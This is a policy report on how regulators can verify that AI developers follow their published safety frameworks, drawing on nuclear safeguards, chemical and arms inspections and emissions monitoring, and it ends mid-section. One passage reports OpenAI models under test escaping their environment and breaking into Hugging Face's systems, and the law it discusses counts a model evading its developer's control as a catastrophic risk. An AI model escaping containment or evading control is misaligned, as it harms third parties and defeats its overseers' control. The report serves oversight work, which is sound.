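# How regulators check that AI developers follow their published safety frameworks without an outside auditor

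## Safety frameworks, the laws that bind developers to them, and what there is to verify

A safety framework is a document an AI company writes to explain how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. Since January 2026, laws have begun to require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Public authorities have difficulty checking whether developers comply, because most of what a framework promises happens inside the company, where they cannot see it.

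### What a framework contains

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lists ten matters that a safety framework, which it calls a "frontier AI framework", must describe. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full list. All ten concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

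For these risks, the developer describes its capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous in one of these ways), the evaluations it uses to check whether a model has reached them, and the safeguards it then applies, which the law calls mitigations. Much of the rest is governance: who reviews the results before a release, when the company revises the framework, how it protects a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) from theft, how it responds to incidents, and what internal arrangements ensure that staff do all this. The last item is internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release.

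SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could set its thresholds very high and still have covered the topic. A different clause gives the framework legal force by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish it, and failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation.

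### From voluntary practice to legal duty

Developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already doing so, but complained that not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to retain an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The legislature then tried to carry out the report's advice with SB 53. That bill also required audits at first, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement and cut the maximum penalty by 90% in response to opposition. Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September 2025, with effect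 from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it close to California's law. The law firm Wiley Rein traces the steps to that final version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical.

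The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also copies the ten topics, and adds a yearly independent audit of compliance, which California had dropped. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, concluded that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The Illinois act, which the governor signed in July, is a partial exception.

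The European Union reached a similar result through a law and a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Providers can show that they do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which signatories write a safety framework. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, spent the first year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It gained powers to compel providers in August 2026 but still prefers to start with dialogue.

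All three American laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. They place the framework duty on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller developers of such models have lighter disclosure and incident-reporting duties. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to the law firm Cooley. The Illinois Attorney General has sole authority to enforce that state's act, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

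| Law | Who must follow a framework or equivalent | In force | Who enforces | Outside audit of compliance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | No | AGORA; Morrison Foerster |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Morrison Foerster; Cooley |
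| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | AI Office | None among the duties the Commission lists | European Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | Yes, every year | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine; Carahsoft |

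SB 53 appears not to have been amended in 2026. On 9 September, however, Governor Newsom signed two related laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary, state-approved tier of "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. Nine days later, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on placing verifiers inside the laboratories, on independent checks of the frameworks, and on a wider definition of "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state.

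The advice came back in November and went further than the request. It proposed that the state set baseline standards in place of the companies and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In early December, KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on these proposals.

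No federal statute displaces the state laws. The Trump administration has tried to override them through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). As introduced in the House in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the change (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill is not close to passing. At a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption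 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord with the president in the autumn promising "robust internal controls", but it is voluntary (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

### Adequacy, implementation and effectiveness

Debate about these laws tends to conflate three questions that need different evidence. Suppose a framework promises that, before staff make wide use of a new model, the company will test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and if it can, will restrict access until stronger filters are in place. The question of adequacy is whether that test and that trigger are strict enough for the danger. The question of implementation is whether the company ran the test on that model before wide use began, and restricted access if the result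 called for it. The question of effectiveness is whether the filters then stop a capable person who is trying to get round them.

A company can follow its safety framework exactly and still create serious risks if the framework is lax. It can also skip a promised test on a model that turns out to be harmless. Safeguards can fail even when staff have installed them exactly as described. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident is strong evidence that some containment measure did not work, but it does not establish whether OpenAI had done what its framework promised. An investigator would need other records to find out.

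In California, whether a developer implements its framework is a legal matter, while whether the framework is adequate is left mostly to public criticism. The baseline standards proposed in November would change that. The AI Office can require a provider to take risk mitigation measures, and this power also covers adequacy and effectiveness. This report is about implementation, but one part of adequacy, the framework's wording, affects whether implementation can be checked. A promise to test "as appropriate" is very hard to break, so nobody can usefully check whether the company kept it.

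### Declarations and the information gap

Other fields handle promises of this kind through monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV). The regulated party or someone else measures an activity, the party declares the result to an authority, and someone checks that the declaration is true. A declaration here is a statement of fact that the authority can hold the party to.

SB 53 covers a fair amount of the first two steps. Developers run their own evaluations, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. The law provides much less for verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement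 to depend on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. Although the group was arguing against the law as a national model, the law's text supports the objection. SB 53 protects employees who come forward and forbids materially false statements about compliance, which may expose or deter a breach, but it sets up no routine check of the statements or the conduct behind them.

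A check of a declaration has to cover both correctness (whether the statements are true) and completeness (whether anything that should be there is missing). A transparency report that accurately summarises four evaluations but omits a fifth, in which the model crossed a threshold, is correct but badly incomplete. An official can test correctness by picking an item and comparing it with the underlying record. To test completeness, the official needs an independent list of what should be there, such as the models the company trained, the evaluations it ran and the dates on which staff gained access. A check's detection probability, the chance that it finds a violation if there is one, can therefore be high for false entries and close to nil for missing ones.

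The developer has such lists, along with the models, the logs of what they did, the full test results, and the staff who know which steps the company skipped under deadline. The regulator starts from published text and summaries. Even the published text may have gaps, since SB 53 lets a developer redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the original for five years. The problem predates the law. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Newsom's expert group found that developers do not always volunteer information about their safety practices or their testing before release. Outsiders whom a company lets in can face the same limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described its access in a 2024 evaluation as "limited".

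The gap is widest for internal deployment. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making the model available to third parties. A model used only internally triggers no public report, even if the company uses it heavily, and customers and academics can't test it. The state receives a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

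European officials are better placed to check compliance, at least on paper. The AI Office can issue an information request, which formally demands documents or answers and carries penalties for refusing or misleading. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it.

### Auditors and inspectors

External auditors and inspectors could each close part of the gap. An external auditor is independent of both the developer and the regulator, checks compliance, and writes a report. An inspector works for the regulator, has legal authority to enter premises or demand records, and reports to the body that can seek a penalty. They also differ in who pays them. Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

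In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind California's auditor registry, warns that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate and may have a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. It also describes one of the November proposals, under which state officials would assign evaluations to auditors so that companies no longer hire their own. These auditors would remain private bodies, but they would be closer to inspectors because the state would assign their work.

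Much of what outside evaluators now do for AI companies is also different from either job. They test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, which provides evidence about risk and effectiveness. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot tell whether the company ran the tests it promised on time and acted on the results.

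## How treaties check what states declare

Arms inspectors have for decades faced an information gap like the one between a regulator and an AI developer. The state has the material, the records and the staff, and inspectors start from what it declares. The most developed system for closing this gap is nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every party without nuclear weapons accepts these checks on all the material in its peaceful nuclear activities.

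### From a declared inventory to a conclusion

Under nuclear safeguards, a state must first report all the nuclear material it is required to declare, no later than 30 days after the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. It also describes the layout and workings of each facility, and inspectors visit to confirm that the plant matches the description. The operator divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones where it can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. The state then reports every change in each zone. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets out the whole procedure.

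The operator keeps accounting records of how much material each batch contains and where it is, and operating records of how the plant ran. Inspectors compare the two with each other, with shipping papers and laboratory results, and with the state's reports. For example, an inspector can use the heat output in a reactor's operating records to estimate how much plutonium formed in the fuel. An operator who wants to understate the plutonium therefore has to falsify the heat output too.

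At intervals, usually once a year, the operator measures everything on hand and closes the account:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and finds 103.5 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 105 kg, so 1.5 kg is unaccounted for.

That gap could come from measurement error rather than theft. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the IAEA expects some discrepancy, because every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. If the combined error in this balance has a standard deviation of 0.6 kg, the gap is 2.5 standard deviations. Measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 80 balances. The IAEA typically sets its alarm at two or three standard deviations, so this gap would trigger an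 alarm set at two (1.2 kg) but not one set at three (1.8 kg).

Which line to use depends on how many false alarms the inspectorate can investigate. If errors follow a normal distribution, the two-deviation line raises a false alarm in about 4.6% of honest balances and the three-deviation line in about 0.3%. But the higher line also misses more real losses. If 1.5 kg were missing, the probability of detecting it would be about 69% with the lower line and 31% with the higher one.

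To judge how much a loss matters, the inspectorate compares it with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The missing 1.5 kg is less than a fifth of that. A loss of 8 kg in one period would be more than 13 times the assumed error and almost impossible to overlook.

Someone who stole 1.5 kg every period would have 9 kg after six, so inspectors also add up the gaps over time. If the errors in each period are independent, the standard deviation of the six-period total is about 1.5 kg, and a 9 kg shortfall stands out clearly. But if a badly calibrated scale is off by the same amount each time, the total error grows as fast as the theft, and the total gap is no easier to detect than a single period's.

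The method is also weaker at large plants. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in the material balance of a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. For a plant handling 5,000 kg a year, that is 50 kg, or more than six significant quantities. Some large plants therefore give inspectors running accounts so that they can calculate the balance more often.

The formula also relies on honest entries. If an operator removes 8 kg but still records a closing stock of 103.5 kg, the calculated gap stays at 1.5 kg. Only someone who measures the containers independently will find that they hold 95.5 kg. Inspectors measure a random sample of containers, whose size depends on the detection probability they want. They then test whether their figures differ from the operator's by more than measurement error can explain.

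Between visits, inspectors use seals and cameras to check that no one has disturbed material they have already measured. A seal shows whether a container has been opened, though it cannot prevent it. Some seals have a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and closing. As long as the seal is intact and the cameras have run without a break, inspectors have what they call "continuity of knowledge" and need not measure the same material again. If a seal is broken or a recording is blank, they have to remeasure the material, but this does not prove that any was diverted.

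When inspectors lose access, they cannot rule out diversion, as happened in Iran. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the declared facilities hit by the military attacks of June 2025, and that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there. A separate IAEA (2026) report records that the agency had warned Iran in January that, without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Iran's withholding of this evidence did not establish that it had diverted any material.

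For routine inspections, the agency gives states at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. It may make some visits without warning. To get more from few visits to fuel factories, it has operators file daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox and sends inspectors at short notice on random dates. Because the operator files its figures before it knows which day inspectors will check, it cannot adjust its records for the visit.

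Analysts at headquarters evaluate the state as a whole. They combine its declarations and the inspection results with open sources and information from third parties, and look for inconsistencies. The agency reports its conclusions to member states every year.

### Iraq and the limits of a correct declaration

Until 1991 this system concentrated on the material and installations that states had declared. During routine inspections, inspectors could see only the records and agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The agreements allowed special inspections elsewhere, but only with the state's consent.

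Iraq had joined the treaty and concluded a safeguards agreement. The IAEA learned about its nuclear activities from twice-yearly inspections of the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, according to Thome (1992), a member of the team that later investigated Iraq's secret weapons programme. Inspectors found no sign that declared material was missing, and the weapons programme went undetected for a decade. Much of it was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself.

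The programme came to light after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose and give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors extraordinary powers. Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 listed only the nuclear material it had already declared under safeguards, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It left out much larger amounts that Iraq had secretly acquired or produced. The second inspection team located uranium enrichment equipment at military camps, but guards refused to let the team in. Inspectors photographed a convoy leaving by a back entrance while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Iraq admitted its electromagnetic enrichment programme only during the third inspection, in July, when it gave details of two large plants and the number of separators in use, according to the IAEA's bulletin.

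Inspectors needed several methods to uncover the rest of Iraq's programme. They wiped surfaces with cloths and analysed the particles for traces of enrichment, traced what Iraq had bought abroad, received intelligence from other governments, and worked through the programme's paperwork. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. Iraq expected him to reveal what he knew, so it handed over large quantities of documents first. By then inspectors understood Iraq's filing system well enough to notice which original reports were missing and to insist on getting them.

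Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, attributes the earlier failure to the whole international community's assumption that states would keep their pledge, so inspectors needed only to verify what states declared. Baute then headed the IAEA's Iraq office and had a stake in showing that the agency was not solely at fault, but the legal limits on routine access support this explanation. Inspectors had been good at checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had very little with which to check whether it was complete.

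In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen both kinds of check. It could take some measures under its existing authority, but others needed new legal powers, which it set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States can adopt the Protocol alongside their safeguards agreements. It extends their declarations beyond nuclear material to uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, waste, exports of specialised equipment and the other buildings on a nuclear site.

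The Protocol also created "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit places on a declared site to make sure that nothing undeclared is there, and other declared places to resolve a question or an inconsistency in the state's declarations. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for an inspection. They may take environmental samples at these places and at locations the state has never declared. The Protocol forbids them from verifying the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so they visit selectively, in response to questions. A state can ask for "managed access", for example to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still do what they need to rule out undeclared activity.

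Baute argues that if inspectors had had such powers, Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, since inspectors already visited the site. But to find a plant hidden elsewhere, they would first have needed a reason to look in the right place, and Baute's account of the 1990s shows that they relied heavily on other governments for leads.

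States can also decline the Protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Protocol in force, while 47 had only the agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Even for states with both, the IAEA takes time to reach the stronger finding, its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. To draw it, the agency must find no indication of undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. It had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to an EU statement to the agency's board.

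### Chemical weapons: inspection on demand

The original text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, includes a right to search undeclared places. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections. States declare any weapons stockpiles and production plants, as well as civilian factories that make or use chemicals with weapons potential. The Convention sorts these chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are. For routine inspections, the OPCW gives 48 hours' notice to factories handling Schedule 2 chemicals, such as an ingredient of mustard gas also used in inks, and 120 hours' notice to those making the more widely used chemicals in Schedule 3.

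Any party can also demand a challenge inspection at any location in another party's territory, declared or not, and the other party cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the border. It can then negotiate limits on what they see, such as covering sensitive equipment, but it must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

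On paper, a challenge inspection is a stronger answer to an incomplete declaration than complementary access. However, no party requested one in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A government that does so makes a public accusation, may reveal its intelligence sources, and gives the accused government a propaganda victory if the inspectors find nothing. It may also face a challenge in return. The power to request an inspection might still have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure how many.

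Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other states helped to remove and destroy. From 2014 an OPCW team examined gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and Syria amended it more than a dozen times. In April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Inspectors could verify the destruction of what Syria declared, but they could not establish that the declaration was complete. The same limit applies to the OPCW's announcement in July 2023 that the world's *declared* chemical stockpiles had been destroyed.

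### New START: counting a few large objects

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, was easier to verify because missile silos, submarines and bombers are few, large and hard to hide from satellites. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other of launches and could make 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*.

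The warheads on a missile cannot be counted from above, and inspectors could not open every missile. Each side therefore gave the other a list of how many warheads each missile carried. In one type of inspection, the inspectors picked a single missile at short notice and counted its warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. One count gave little information about hundreds of missiles, but a government that had falsified the list could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

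In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. American officials then had to rely on national technical means, chiefly satellites and intercepted signals. According to FAS's *The Aftermath*, they concluded that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but that in 2024 it was probably close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. They could rule out a large violation remotely but could not tell whether there had been a small one, which was the kind of question inspections were meant to answer.

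The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year without verification, and the press reported last-minute talks on the day of expiry, but neither president had approved an arrangement. As of that month, the two arsenals had no binding limits and the two countries were not actively negotiating new ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

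### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no verification body. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries and built up a very large secret weapons programme after ratifying it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to send inspectors. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the outbreak's military origin only in 1992.

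The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to make up for its lack of verification. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year on laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but no one verifies the submissions, and for most of the treaty's history fewer than half of the members sent any. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol with mandatory declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. In 2006 the parties created a support unit with three staff, who collect the submissions but have no power to investigate them. In 2022 Russia became the first state to bring a formal complaint under the convention to the Security Council, over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation. That December the parties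 set up a working group to discuss compliance and verification again, among other subjects.

The American objection had some merit. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample in days and destroy it just as fast, and much of the equipment is also used to make vaccines, so an inspector would learn little from weighing stocks. But without any inspections, states also had no credible way to clear themselves of suspicion. Iraq had the same problem when inspectors were away from 1998 to 2002. According to Baute, satellite images, defectors' stories and purchase records encouraged the most pessimistic interpretations. Inspectors who returned had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme by March 2003, and the American-led search after the invasion did not contradict that finding.

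### CFC-11: emissions that no state had reported

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and report their production and consumption each year. The treaty has no international inspectors, but it has an unusual advantage because scientists can measure the banned gases in the air wherever they come from.

CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, breaks down slowly, with an atmospheric lifetime of roughly 50 years. The calculation resembles a nuclear material balance, with the atmosphere as the store:

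emissions in a year = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount that broke down

States had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so the remaining emissions should have come from old foam and equipment and declined gradually. The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (±5,000), or about 25%.

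Changes in the movement of air between layers of the atmosphere can also alter the concentration without new emissions, and the team's more detailed models suggested that the true rise might be as little as half the estimate. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new northern source. CFC-11 also began to arrive at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii together with other industrial gases. The team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

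Global averages could not show which country the emissions came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that sample air blowing off the mainland, and ran weather models backwards to locate the sources. It found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest was not traced to a location, partly because the monitoring network does not cover much of the world.

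The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, obtained evidence that air samples could not provide. In its 2018 report *Blowing It*, 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11 to make foam. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. The check worked, but about six years passed between the start of the anomaly and its publication, and the measurements did not show whether the Chinese government had known of the production when it filed its reports.

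### What carries over to AI developers

Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that plutonium that enters a plant must leave it, stay in it or decay at a known rate. Nothing that a safety framework covers behaves this way, and in this respect AI is closer to biology than to plutonium. A company can copy a model's weights without reducing the original, and if staff skip a dangerous-capability test, no material goes missing.

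Computing power is the nearest substitute for nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that the nuclear comparison is attractive because the hardware that the largest models need is scarce and physically large. Several proposals would have inspectors account for the use of AI chips. This might reveal a model that the company had not mentioned, but it would not show that staff had tested the model before they began to use it, or that managers had acted on the result.

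A regulator can build a weaker kind of balance from the promises in a company's framework. If the company declares five models above its testing threshold and promises four tests for each, there should be 20 sets of results. An official who receives 20 will find none missing. But if the company also has an undeclared sixth model above the threshold, used only internally, there should be 24, even though the 20 received may all be accurate. The undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha posed the same problem, and better measurement of the declared material would not have solved it. For AI treaties, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates checking declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones.

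Several of the inspectors' methods don't depend on a conserved quantity. An official can compare records that different people kept for different purposes, such as test results, staff access logs and computing bills, so that a false entry in one escapes notice only if it agrees with all the others. Tamper-evident logs can serve as seals, though like seals they protect only what was there when someone applied them. A developer could file its test results as it produced them, before it knew which ones an official would ask to see in full. States have accepted managed access for enrichment plants and chemical factories, so it is a tested answer to the objection that inspection would expose trade secrets.

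AI regulators have no agreed counterpart to the significant quantity, which lets an IAEA analyst say that 1.5 kg is less than a fifth of the amount that matters. If a regulator finds that a company completed one of its 20 tests one week after staff gained access to the model, the regulator must judge from the framework's wording and the circumstances whether the lapse is trivial.

Treaty obligations rest on states' consent, so Russia could suspend New START and states can decline the Additional Protocol. Regulators have one clear advantage over treaty inspectors, because a company doing business in California cannot opt out of SB 53 and a court can order it to produce documents. But the law gives state officials no equivalent of complementary access, the right to inspect a site when something in a declaration looks inconsistent. Officials may need outside evidence to know that there is something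 to question, as with CFC-11, and a model that only the company's own staff use may leave little of it.

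## How emissions trading and trade schemes check what companies report

A domestic regulator can dictate how a company measures its own conduct and set the consequences of missing data in advance, which treaty inspectors can rarely do. The US Acid Rain Program has done both since 1995. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks power plants' reports with its own software and staff, and the plants need no outside auditor.

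Congress created the programme in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that makes rain acidic. The government issues a limited number of allowances, each covering one ton of emissions, which plants may trade. After each year a plant gives up one allowance for every ton it reported, so a plant that under-reports saves money. In 2023 the sulphur dioxide rules applied to 3,236 generating units at 1,135 power plants, according to EPA's *Progress Report*.

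### Monitors in the smokestack

Coal-fired units have a continuous monitoring system in the stack. It measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide and how fast the gas flows, then multiplies the two to get the mass emitted each hour. The plant must account for every hour a unit runs, including start-ups and breakdowns. Units that burn oil or gas may estimate emissions from their fuel use, and the smallest emitters may use default rates that EPA has deliberately set high.

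A monitor that reads low would save the plant money, so staff regularly test it against bottled gas of known concentration, from suppliers that EPA audits. Once or twice a year, a testing team also brings a second set of instruments to the stack and compares the readings. Monitors that come within 7.5% of these instruments need only one such test a year. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006), by EPA officials Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, puts the average error at 2.5% or less. If a monitor reads low by more than chance would explain, the plant must scale its reported emissions up.

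The testers work for the plant or for a firm it pays. To limit this conflict of interest, the plant must announce tests in advance so that federal and state officials can watch. A responsible official also certifies that each report is "true, accurate, and complete", and can be fined or imprisoned if the certification is false.

Plants file their hourly data electronically every quarter. The filing software runs thousands of checks for arithmetic errors, missing tests and inconsistencies. EPA staff then look for figures that obey the rules but seem odd, as EPA's *Part 75 CEMS Desk Audit Guide* (2022) explains. The same value repeated for a long period is suspicious, and a steady fall in carbon dioxide concentration may mean that air is leaking into the system. Staff sometimes compare the data with what the plant reported to another agency, the Energy Information Administration. EPA also has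 screening tools that it does not share with plants, so they cannot adjust their reports to pass those tests. One of these tools looks for units whose fuel use does not match their electricity output.

EPA uses these checks to help choose plants to audit, and it picks others at random. In a remote audit, which may take 12 to 16 weeks, the plant sends maintenance logs, minute-by-minute test data and photographs. The auditor can compare the number engraved on a gas cylinder with the one in the plant's computer.

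If a plant has too few allowances at the end of the year, it owes a fixed sum per excess ton without a court case. The penalty for 2026 is $5,200 a ton, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The plant must also make up the missing allowances the next year. In 2004, the owners of four units paid about $1.4 million for 465 excess tons. Allowances for those tons would have cost $139,500.

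Schakenbach and colleagues report compliance above 99%, and EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) shows that every facility in the programme held enough allowances for 2022. Both findings rely on *reported* emissions, so they cannot show that the reports were true. The accuracy tests are better evidence of that. Satellite measurements and rain samples also confirm a large fall in sulphur pollution. Plants' reported emissions were 93% lower in 2022 than in 1995, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024), though other regulations and the shift from coal to gas contributed to the fall.

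### What a missing hour costs

Monitors break down and fail tests, so some hours have no valid measurement. If a plant could leave those hours out, an operator who expected high emissions would have a reason to switch the monitor off. Federal rules therefore prescribe a substitute value for those hours, which becomes less favourable to the plant as gaps grow longer or the monitor's availability falls. Availability is the share of the unit's last 8,760 operating hours (a full year of continuous running) with valid data.

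Suppose a coal unit usually emits gas with 400 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur dioxide, which comes to one ton an hour. Over its last 720 hours of valid readings, the concentration was above 440 ppm for one hour in ten and above 480 ppm for one in twenty, and it peaked at 600 ppm. The dirtiest coal it might burn would give 1,000 ppm, which is its "maximum potential concentration". The table applies the current rule, from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, to this unit.

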